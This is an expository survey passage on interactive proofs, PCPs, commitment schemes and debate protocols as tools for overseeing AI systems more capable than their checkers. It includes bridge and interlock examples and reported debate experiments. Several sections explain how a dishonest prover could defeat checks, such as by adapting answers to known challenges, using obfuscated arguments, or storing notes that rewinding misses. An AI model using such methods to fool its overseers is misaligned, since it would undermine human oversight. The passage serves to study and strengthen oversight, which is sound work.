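*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) gives the general bound as m·d/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest degree in any one of them, and |F| is the number of values to choose from. For the interlock this gives 6/101, which is slightly looser because the formula uses the highest degree for every round. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves a bound of the same form, and software has checked the proof line by line.

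The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the random number at which that polynomial will be checked. If it had known that the first random number would be 10, it could have sent 44 + 17z − z². The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 3, as the lie requires, and its value at 10 is the correct value, 13. The prover could then have answered every later question honestly.

A larger prime makes the error much smaller. Suppose an interlock has 100 components, which appear 900 times in all in its formula. The degree of g in each variable is at most the number of times that variable appears, so the checker receives 100 polynomials with at most 1,000 coefficients between them. The prime must be larger than 2¹⁰⁰, because a smaller one could give two possible counts the same remainder. With such a prime, the checker accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷. A claimed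 count of zero means that no combination of faults defeats the interlock. Such a claim probably has no short written witness, but the checker can confirm it in 100 rounds of questions.

### What the prover has to compute

All of this assumes a prover that can find the right polynomials. The direct method, which Goldreich describes, is to evaluate g often enough to determine each polynomial. For the small interlock this takes 12 evaluations in the first round, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, a total of 18, when listing every combination needs only 8. With 100 components, the first round alone takes more than 2⁹⁹ evaluations, which no AI system could carry out. IP = PSPACE places no limit on the prover's running time, so it describes what a weak checker could confirm if a strong enough prover existed.

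In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked what remains possible when the honest prover must also be practical. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations (gates) in which each gate uses the results of earlier ones. The circuit's size S is the number of gates, and its depth d is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the result of the one before. For circuits with a short description, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in S, and the checker runs in time about (n + d) times a power of log S, where n is the length of the input. Proofs with a polynomial-time prover and a nearly linear-time checker are called doubly efficient.

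The protocol starts from the circuit's output and works backward one layer at a time. A polynomial encodes the values of all the gates in a layer, so any claim about that layer can be written as a sum over the layer below. Sum-check reduces this claim to two claims about the lower layer's polynomial, one for each input of a gate, which give its values at two random points. The parties then combine these into a claim about one new point, using a method that Lund and colleagues had introduced, because otherwise the number of claims would double with every layer. The last claim is about the input, which the checker already has and can evaluate for itself.

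Goldreich works through a problem that resembles a search for common causes of failure. Suppose a system has 2,000 components, and engineers have listed every pair that a single event could disable together. A prover claims that no four components are all paired with one another. There are about 665 billion groups of four. The honest prover's work grows roughly with the number of groups, while the checker's grows roughly with the length of the list of pairs, which is at most 2 million. This claim is also that something does not exist, but this time a real computer could do the prover's work, though the computation would be heavy.

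These proofs save the client from repeating a computation, but they can't make an infeasible one feasible. As Goldreich points out, they exist only for problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, since anybody could solve a problem that has such a proof by running the honest prover and the checker together. The checker's time also grows with the depth of the computation, which limits how much work the proofs save in engineering. A bridge simulation with ten million time steps, each calculated from the one before, has a depth of at least ten million.

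*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reports how long proving and checking took for one test computation. The computation ran an image classifier on many partial views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote, so a few wrong answers could not change the result. Compared with running the computation on 67 million views, proving took about 60 times as long and checking took about an eighth as long, not counting the checker's one-time reading of the circuit. Below roughly 7 million views, repeating the computation would have been quicker than checking it. Such a protocol helps only when the computation is very large and the prover's time is much cheaper than the checker's.

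### Reading a few bits of a long proof

Sum-check needs a prover who is present to answer questions, whereas a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written document that the checker samples at random. Arora, Lund and colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which applies to every problem in NP, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*. For an input of length n, the checker uses at most c·log n random bits to decide where to look and reads q bits of the proof, where c and q are constants. If the claim is true, some proof passes every time. If the claim is false, every supposed proof fails with probability at least 1/2.

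The number q does not grow with the claim or the proof. The course notes *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* give 100 as an example, and Harsha notes in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs* (2004) that even three bits suffice. Repeating the test k times with fresh random choices reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to 2⁻ᵏ. If each test reads 100 bits, 20 tests read 2,000 bits and reduce that chance to about one in a million, whether the proof is a million bits long or a trillion. The 2,000 bits do not include the claim itself, which the checker may still have to read in full.

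Engineers already spot-check documents, with far weaker results. Suppose one of a drawing's 10,000 dimensions is wrong, and an inspector compares three chosen at random with the correct values. Because the error appears in only one place, the inspector has a 3 in 10,000 (0.03 percent) chance of finding it, and would need to compare 5,000 dimensions to have an even chance.

The proofs in the theorem are different because the prover has to rewrite them in a format that spreads any error almost everywhere. Polynomials can do this. Suppose the 10,000 dimensions are whole numbers of millimeters and are treated as the values of a polynomial at the points 0 to 9,999. Working modulo the prime 1,000,003, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 9,999 fits them. The prover writes out a table of its values at all 1,000,003 points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 9,999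 points, so changing one dimension changes more than 99 percent of the table. An inspector who compared three random entries with the table for the correct drawing would miss the error less than one time in a million.

Unlike that inspector, the checker of a PCP has no correct table to compare with. The prover encodes a full record of the computation in a table, and the checker tests whether the entries are consistent with one another. Since a dishonest prover could write down anything, the checker must establish that the table is close to that of a low-degree polynomial and that the encoded record obeys the rules of the computation. Arora and colleagues reduce the amount of reading by applying the same method to the checker's own decision. That decision is a small computation, so the prover can supply a proof of it, and the checker samples this second proof instead of reading everything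 the first test requires. If the two checkers separately read q₁(n) and q₂(n) bits, the combined checker reads about q₂(q₁(n)).

A later proof makes the spreading easier to follow. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, starts with a list of small constraints that can all be satisfied only if the claim is true. If the claim is false, any attempt to satisfy them breaks at least one, but perhaps only one in 10,000, like the wrong dimension on the drawing. Each round of her rewriting multiplies the length of the list by a constant and roughly doubles the smallest fraction of constraints that must be broken, until that fraction reaches a fixed level. Thirteen doublings are more than enough to reach that level from one in 10,000. A checker who tests a few random constraints then has a good chance of finding a broken one.

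The checker doesn't have to trust the prover to rewrite the proof properly, because no proof of a false claim passes reliably, however it is written. But only text can be rewritten this way. An inspector who samples three of the 10,000 welds on a finished bridge is in the same position as the inspector with the drawing, because nobody can re-encode steel so that one bad weld weakens all the others.

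### Fixing the proof before reading it

The guarantee of one half holds only if the prover wrote the proof before the checker chose where to look. If the prover keeps the proof and only answers requests for individual bits, it can see which test the checker is running and invent bits that pass it, even if no single proof could pass all the tests. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the checker must either hold the entire proof or have some assurance that the prover can't change it after the first request. Holding it may be impractical, since the rewritten record of a long simulation could fill many disks.

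Joe Kilian found a way around this in 1992 using a cryptographic hash function. *The Hunting of the SNARK* describes his protocol as an exchange of four messages:

1. The checker sends the prover a hash function.
2. The prover writes the PCP and hashes it in small blocks. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one string, the root, is left. It sends the root.
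3. The checker sends the random choices that determine which bits it wants.
4. The prover sends those bits, each with the neighboring hashes on the path up to the root. The checker recomputes every path and accepts if all of them end at the root and the bits pass the PCP test.

The root is a commitment, which binds the prover to one document without revealing the document to the checker. To change a bit afterward, the prover would need to find a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. For a proof of 2⁴⁰ bits (137 gigabytes) and a hash of 256 bits, each path has about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. A checker who wants 2,000 bits receives about 2.6 megabytes.

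Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. The protocol is safe only if the prover can't find one. Theorists call such a system an argument, and reserve "proof" for systems that are sound against provers of unlimited power. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) shows that the total error is at most the PCP's own error, plus the chance of breaking the commitment, plus a tolerance that the analyst chooses. This bound requires the hash to withstand an attacker who runs much longer than the cheating prover, by a factor of about 2⁶⁰ for a proof of 2⁴⁰ bits and a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰. This factor disappears if we treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is.

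This assumption is uncomfortable for a client overseeing a superhuman designer, because it assumes a limit on the designer's abilities, which the client can't assess. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should depend on cryptography at all. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. Those results concern a different problem from finding hash collisions, so they don't directly undermine Kilian's protocol.

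Their alternative relies on the AI model being software. The checker saves the model's state just after it has worked out its proof, asks for one bit of the proof, then restores the saved state before asking for the next. This rewinding removes any memory of earlier questions, so the model's answers can't depend on them, just as if it had written the whole proof down in advance. In one comparison, replacing the cryptography in an existing system with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from accepting a higher chance of passing a false proof, which is reasonable because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run. If it could produce written proofs offline, it could keep trying until one passed, which would take only about 25 attempts at a 4 percent chance of success.

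Rewinding fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore. It also requires control of the machine, which a client buying a design from an outside firm won't have. Another approach is to question two provers who cannot communicate, which requires neither cryptography nor saved states.

### What the checker has confirmed

Both kinds of proof certify that a stated computation gives a stated output. In the interlock example, the checker confirmed that the formula is true for exactly 4 of 8 combinations. For the bridge, a PCP could certify that a specific program, run on a specific design file, reports a maximum sag of 41 mm. If the two sensors share a power cable that the formula leaves out, the count of 4 is still correct and the proof passes. The bridge proof also passes if the program uses the wrong stiffness for steel.

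Both also need the computation written out in full. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) describes sum-check for a formula that both the prover and the checker know, and Arora and colleagues build their proofs for circuits of additions and multiplications. To use either on a simulation, somebody has to specify every operation, including how each number is rounded. Unless the circuit has a short description, the checker must also read all of it at least once, because two circuits that differ in a single gate can give different outputs. A client who applies the same simulation to hundreds of designs can do this reading once for all of them.

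*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) observes that the classical theorems assume a computation given in a well-defined mathematical form. Sum-check relies on this in its last step, where the checker evaluated g with the relay in state 10, the main sensor in state 5 and the backup in state 20. A polynomial has a value at those states, but a test rig can only run the interlock with each part working or broken, and an engineer judging the interlock would not know what state 10 meant. Sum-check therefore does not carry over to checks that use a test rig or an engineer's judgment. Lund and colleagues noted in their original paper that their theorem can fail when the parties consult an oracle.

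## What do two competing experts add to the check?

If a second expert argues against the first, the checker no longer has to ask about impossible states such as a relay in state 10. Every question can be about a real combination of working and broken parts.

Theorists call this arrangement a refereed game. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines it as a conversation between a polynomial-time verifier (the referee) and two provers of unlimited computational power. The yes-prover tries to make the referee accept a claim, and the no-prover tries to make it reject. If the claim is true, some yes-prover must win with high probability against every no-prover. If it is false, some no-prover must win with high probability against every yes-prover. The referee therefore relies on a no-prover who is able and willing to expose a false claim, whereas the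 checker in NP and in interactive proofs can catch one without help.

Suppose a prover again claims that 3 combinations of faults defeat the three-part interlock, when the true number is 4. The referee asks it to split the count by the state of the relay, and it claims 2 with the relay working and 1 with the relay failed. The opponent points to the 1, which should be 2. The prover splits that 1 into 1 with the main sensor working and 0 with the main sensor failed, and the opponent points to the 0. The prover can only split 0 into 0 and 0, and the opponent picks the case where the backup sensor has failed too. Only the combination with all three parts broken is left. The referee evaluates the formula once, finds that these faults defeat the interlock, and rejects the claim.

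The referee needed no random numbers or polynomial, and an engineer could settle the last question on a test rig. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same method to count prime numbers. It proposes that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of the systems argue and judging which one won.

### Thirty questions about a billion steps

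The same idea works for simulations. Suppose two experts each simulate a train crossing the bridge, in 2³⁰ steps (about 1.07 billion), and report different values for the maximum sag. The referee has only a laptop and can't repeat the run. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how the referee can find the right answer if at least one expert is honest.

The state of the simulation at a given step consists of all the numbers that the next step depends on, such as the position and speed of every point in the model, along with the largest sag so far. The experts agree on the state at step 0 but disagree on the final state. The referee asks each expert for a hash of the state at the midpoint. If the hashes match, the referee keeps the second half of the run, and if they differ, it keeps the first half. Either way, the experts agree on the state at the start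 of the remaining interval and disagree on the state at its end.

| Round | Step in question | Hashes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | match | 536,870,912 to 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | differ | 536,870,912 to 805,306,368 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | match | 671,088,640 to 805,306,368 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | differ | 671,088,640 to 738,197,504 |

After 30 rounds, the interval is a single step. The referee asks for the state before that step, checks it against the hash both experts gave, and computes the step. At most one expert's hash will match the result.

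An honest expert always wins if nobody can find two states with the same hash. All of its hashes are correct, so any state both experts agree on is correct. The referee therefore starts the last step from a correct state and gets the honest expert's result.

In 30 rounds the referee receives 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes if each is 256 bits long, and then one full state. Each expert can avoid storing a billion states by saving the state at the start of the remaining interval and rerunning the simulation from there. This takes half a run for the first midpoint, a quarter for the next, and less than one extra run in total. Doubling the length of the simulation adds only one round, whereas in the doubly efficient proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, the checker's time grew with the number of steps that had to be done in sequence.

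Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks in *Verde*. A single training step of a large model can be too much for the referee to run, so their protocol then finds the disputed operation within that step, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They estimate that the whole method takes less than ten times the computing resources of running the program once, while a cryptographic proof from a single prover would take at least 10,000 times.

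### What the referee takes for granted

This method needs only one truthful expert, even among many liars, whereas a majority vote needs most of the experts to be truthful. But Arun and colleagues point out that if every expert is dishonest, the referee will still reject all but one of them and accept a wrong result from the last. If two experts report the same wrong sag, the referee has no dispute to settle. This can happen without collusion, since two firms that rent the same data center can suffer the same fault. Two AI systems trained on the same data could likewise make the same mistake.

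The experts must also agree on the starting state. For the bridge, this includes its geometry, the stiffness of its steel and the weight of the train. If they disagree about the stiffness, they already disagree at step 0, and halving the run can't help, so somebody has to test the steel.

The two experts must also apply the same rule at every step. Two engineering firms would often use different software, divide the bridge into different elements and choose different time steps, so their runs would have no common states to compare. The referee can determine which firm ran an agreed program correctly, but not which of two programs describes the bridge better.

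Finally, honest experts must get results identical to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. A calculator that keeps three digits turns 100 + 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, so two honest experts could send different hashes, and the referee would find at least one at fault.

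Arun and colleagues wrote replacement operations that always add numbers in the same order. These increased the running time of a billion-parameter language model by about 60 percent on a large graphics processor. On a smaller one, training the model took 374 percent longer. The operations do not yet support programs that run across several processors.

The referee can't avoid the problem by ignoring small differences, because a dishonest expert could then add a billionth of a millimeter to the sag at every step. After 2³⁰ steps the result would be off by more than a millimeter, though no single step would look wrong.

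### How far debate reaches

Irving and colleagues studied which questions a debate can answer if the judge is a polynomial-time procedure H and both debaters see every message. A judge who hears no arguments can answer a question q only by computing H(q), which covers the problems in P. If one debater, Alice, may supply a witness x, the judge can answer any question in NP. If a second debater, Bob, may reply with y, Alice wins exactly when

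there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

She needs an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

With a second, competing expert, the judge no longer needs randomness or algebra. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses competing provers for this reason when a check relies on human judgment. The second expert does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can check, because interactive proofs with one prover also reach PSPACE.

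Private questioning makes the games more powerful. A computer with polynomial memory can explore every open debate, as it can every conversation with a single prover, so open debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE. If the referee questions each prover in private, a prover has to answer without knowing what the other has said, and exploring the debates this way no longer works. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits Feige and Kilian with showing that such games can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Other theorists had already shown that the games can't settle any problem outside EXP.

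PSPACE covers simulations that run for exponentially many steps, as long as each state is short enough to write down. EXP also covers simulations whose states are exponentially large. However, Feige and Kilian's proof relies on arithmetization, so like sum-check it doesn't apply to checks that use a test rig.

### Perfect players and real ones

All these results assume that both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues say that debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE, while a judge who assesses answers directly can answer only questions in NP. An answer that would be correct if both sides played perfectly is very different from one that the judge could confirm alone.

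Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can tell who won a game between two strong players by counting the score at the end. The result is evidence that the winner's opening move was good, but only because the loser was strong enough to punish a bad one. The full reason the move was good is the tree of all possible games, and the novice has seen only one path through it.

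A witness for an NP claim proves the claim no matter who supplied it, but a debate transcript shows only that this opponent did not refute the winner's argument. If Bob overlooks the best reply to a false claim, Alice wins, and the transcript may look as convincing as an honest one. Even in the halving procedure, recomputing the last step proves only that one expert made a false statement. The other expert's answer could still be wrong, unless the referee already knows that one of them is truthful.

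Debate is supposed to use incentives to produce a truthful expert. Each debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### Debaters with limited time

Perfect play can require impossible amounts of computation. The opponent in the interlock debate had to know which half of the count was false. For an interlock with 100 components, each half covers 2⁹⁹ combinations.

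Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more time than the computation takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited time. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

This version uses cross-examination, in which the questioner questions separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. This is easy with a language model, because the questioner can run it again without the earlier debate in its input. Guan and colleagues' rewinding also relies on the ability to rerun software.

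In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of one question to a human. The table omits constant factors.

| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| With cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| With cross-examination, when people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

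For a computation of 2³⁰ steps, log T is 30, so the honest debater does roughly 30 times the work of the computation, and the judge does roughly 30 times the work of reading one question.

The last row covers questions on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

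K measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most ε on every question, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" changes by less than Kε. The debate helps only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, but in the worst case K is about as large as T.

A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires Alice's prediction to be accurate to within 1/600, and the judge tests the prediction by taking about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version in Lean, with different constants.

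A more basic limitation is that debate requires a complete argument that people could check given enough time. For a bridge, the debaters would need a written justification for every member, joint and load, even though the judge would read only one line of it. The theorems do not cover a design that an AI system reached by a computation with no such justification.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

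Debates that break a claim into smaller claims, as in the interlock example, don't need the whole argument in writing. But they are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Dishonest debaters came upon such arguments when OpenAI researchers held debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

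The standard example uses a number n that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Alice claims that n is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of n into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob learns from a fast test that n is not prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false, but he would have to factor n to say which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose again. He would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to catch her.

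Here both debaters know the argument has a flaw, and the dishonest one still wins. So the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails for debaters with realistic limits, at least under these rules.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last subclaim.

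Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of n into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one does, but not which, so he gives each claim a 90 percent probability. If she picks a range, it most likely has no factor, and Bob's estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten, he gives the claim about each part 99 percent and is only 1 point off. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can find.

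The proof shows that for any Alice there is a Bob whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average, and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. The proof doesn't provide a way to build him, because its construction uses the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to produce such a Bob.

An honest Alice faces a new risk because Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. The guarantee for her therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem incorrect. A July 2026 revision fixed the error.

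Engineering arguments differ widely in stability. Suppose ten hangers hold up a bridge deck, and the deck falls if any one fails. If Bob says that exactly one hanger is faulty but he doesn't know which, he gives each hanger a 10 percent chance of being faulty and the deck a 100 percent chance of falling, so ρ is 10. If the deck can survive the loss of any one hanger, at least two must be faulty to bring it down. Bob would then have to give each hanger a 20 percent chance of being faulty, and ρ drops to 5. Redundancy therefore makes the argument more stable as well as the bridge safer.

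The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debaters subdivide a claim. Suppose the claim is that a simulation of 2³⁰ steps is correct, and the debaters repeatedly divide it into two halves that must both be correct. Then ρ = 2 and d = 30, so training would need about a billion debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. For such a computation, the client should instead use the halving procedure with two experts who can both run the simulation. Alice also can't divide a claim into many parts at once, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³𐞥 for q subclaims, which is about a billion for the ten hangers.

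If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Like Christiano's advice to send back doubtful work, this gives up completeness to keep soundness. But soundness here means only that a dishonest Alice does badly on average over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. That can be good enough for training an AI system, but not for a client who needs the right verdict on a single bridge.

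### Experiments with human and model judges

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a weak classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

Debates about written texts gave less consistent results. In early experiments with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, debate often made judges no more accurate than simpler methods did, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Michael and colleagues let the debaters write freely and quote from the text, and let the judge take part. The judges gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so they could express doubt when a debate had not helped them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reviewed this and two other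 experiments from 2023 and 2024, and saw some signs that debate makes judgments more accurate.

Recent results depend heavily on who the judge is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before the debate, so that knowledge they already had would not count as a benefit of debate. Human judges improved, but weaker language models showed no comparable gains in most settings. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. The drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Claude's percentages would fit a set of only 95 questions, in which case it answered six fewer correctly after debate. Still, a client can't assume that a debate will help whatever judge is available.

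*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training signals, with a weaker model judging a stronger model's answer after seeing a critic's argument. It also describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, code with hidden backdoors, and war games. For a given gap in skill between overseer and overseen, oversight succeeded most often in debate. But the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger, and a client would be moving toward stronger systems.

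*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has the experts cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. As with the halving procedure, the goal is to leave the judge with one small question. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average, and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions.

None of the tasks named here was an engineering design, and the closest was finding backdoors in code. Debate experiments usually use questions with known answers, so the researchers can assign one debater to defend the right answer, and the judge knows that one side is correct. A client with a new bridge design cannot assume that either expert is right, because both may have missed the same fault.

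## Can a check stay cheap when the design must work under every condition?

A judge in a debate about a bridge may only have to look at one disputed load, but the designer's claim covers every load that the specification allows. Most engineering requirements are like this. The truss in the NP example had to carry one fixed load, whereas a real bridge must survive every permitted combination of trains, wind and temperature. The full requirement reads

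there is a design x such that, for every condition y, R(x, y) accepts,

where R is a quick test of one design under one condition.

Once a prover submits a design x, the "there is" is settled, and the remaining claim is that R(x, y) accepts for every condition y. The checker can run R on one condition at a time, but a hundred passes don't rule out a failure on the next. Checking the design therefore means searching for a condition that makes it fail.

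The claim that a design works under every condition belongs to coNP. A single failing condition is a short proof that the claim is false, but there may be no short proof that it is true. The hardest problems in coNP, called coNP-complete, are the NP-complete problems with "yes" and "no" swapped, so a fast method for solving any one of them would prove that P equals NP.

The original question, whether some design survives every condition, belongs to a larger class called Σ₂ᵖ. This class is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP form the first level. A machine that answered any NP question instantly could check a design in one step by determining whether a failing condition exists. Producing a design would still require a search like the one for the truss, with the machine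 in place of the 120 operations.

So producing a design still seems one level harder than checking it. But even a check that is much easier than the search can take longer than the client can wait.

*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) adds more than 70 problems to those known to be among the hardest on the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Many come from robust optimization, which looks for the choice that does best in the worst case. Problems reach the third level when someone can respond to the conditions, as when a flood barrier's operators choose which gates to close once they know the water level.

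One second-level problem is related to truss sizing. In an ordinary knapsack problem, the value of each item is known. Deineko and Woeginger instead gave each value a range and asked for the selection that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best choice in hindsight. This change moves the problem from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) describes. The paper also cites a seminar report's finding that methods for NP-complete problems do not directly carry over to robust ones.

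### Twenty wagons and a million arrangements

Some structures can still be checked quickly. Suppose a bridge carries several sidings with room for 20 parked wagons, and each place may be full or empty. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 arrangements, so a computer that needs one minute to analyze each would take about two years to check them all.

If the steel stretches in proportion to the load and the bridge bends only slightly, the forces from separate wagons simply add up. The force in a member is then

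a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a₂₀s₂₀,

where sᵢ is 1 if place i is full and 0 if it is empty, and aᵢ is the force that wagon i would cause alone. A positive number means that the wagon stretches the member, and a negative one means that it squeezes it.

The greatest tension is the sum of the positive coefficients. It occurs when those places are full and the others are empty, because removing any of those wagons or adding another could only reduce the total. With five places and coefficients of 12, −7, 3, −4 and 9 kilonewtons, two sums cover all 32 arrangements. The greatest tension is 12 + 3 + 9 = 24 kilonewtons, and the greatest compression is 7 + 4 = 11 kilonewtons.

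For the full bridge, the computer runs one analysis for each of the 20 wagons, which takes 20 minutes and gives the coefficients for every member. Each worst case is then a sum of at most 20 terms. The result also covers the infinitely many conditions in which wagons are partly loaded, since letting sᵢ take values between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum.

The shortcut fails if the wagons are not independent, for example if the railway forbids certain pairs of places from being full together. The sum of the positive coefficients is still a safe upper limit, so a client could insist on that limit and pay for a heavier bridge than necessary. Finding the true worst case means choosing the set of full wagons that has the largest total and contains no forbidden pair. For an arbitrary list of pairs, this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

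It also fails if the forces from separate loads can't be added to get the force under the combined load. A cable pulls when taut and carries no force when slack, so each pattern of taut and slack cables gives a different structure. Within one pattern the forces add as before, but 30 cables have about a billion patterns.

### Circuits and uncertain machines

Chip designers often replace a circuit with a faster one and must show that both always give the same output. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A single input on which the circuits differ proves they are not equivalent, but nobody knows a method for proving equivalence that is always fast. The problem is coNP-complete. If one circuit always outputs 0, proving equivalence means showing that no input makes the other output 1, which is satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem,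 with the yes and no answers swapped. Software can often finish quickly when the new circuit resembles the old one, because it can match them piece by piece.

Control engineers meet the same difficulty when they know the parts of a machine only approximately. Suppose two motors raise the two ends of a lifting bridge span. Let x and y be the errors in the heights of the ends, which change at the rates

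x′ = −x + ay and y′ = bx − y.

Each motor corrects its own error, but an error at either end also disturbs the other, with strength a in one direction and b in the other. For positive a and b, the errors die away exactly when ab is less than 1. If both strengths lie between 0.5 and 0.9, ab is at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so this one multiplication shows that the errors die away in every case.

A linear model of a machine with ten changing quantities has a ten-by-ten table of coefficients, 100 in all. If engineers know each coefficient exactly, a computer can test stability in polynomial time. If each can vary within a range, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set every coefficient to one end of its range. Even testing all of those is not enough, because a machine can be stable at every extreme and unstable somewhere in between. Theorists call a table of ranges an interval matrix, and deciding whether every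 machine within it is stable is NP-hard.

A slightly different kind of uncertainty is easy to handle. Engineers can also describe such a machine by a single polynomial. If the polynomial's coefficients vary independently, each within its own range, a theorem by Vladimir Kharitonov reduces the check to four polynomials, however many coefficients there are.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are a useful test because running one on a single input is easy, but engineers want guarantees about all inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The networks took less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network uses five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, to score five pieces of advice, such as "strong right".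 Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the measurements vary continuously, so a failure could lie between the tested points.

Each network has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, much as a cable carries tension when taut and nothing when slack. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is linear and a computer can check it quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

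Katz and colleagues designed an algorithm that postpones the choice between treating a ReLU as active or inactive. It searches for an input that violates the requirement and lets some ReLUs temporarily hold impossible values, which it repairs one at a time. It splits the search into the two cases only when it has repaired the same ReLU several times. The team found that the algorithm often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

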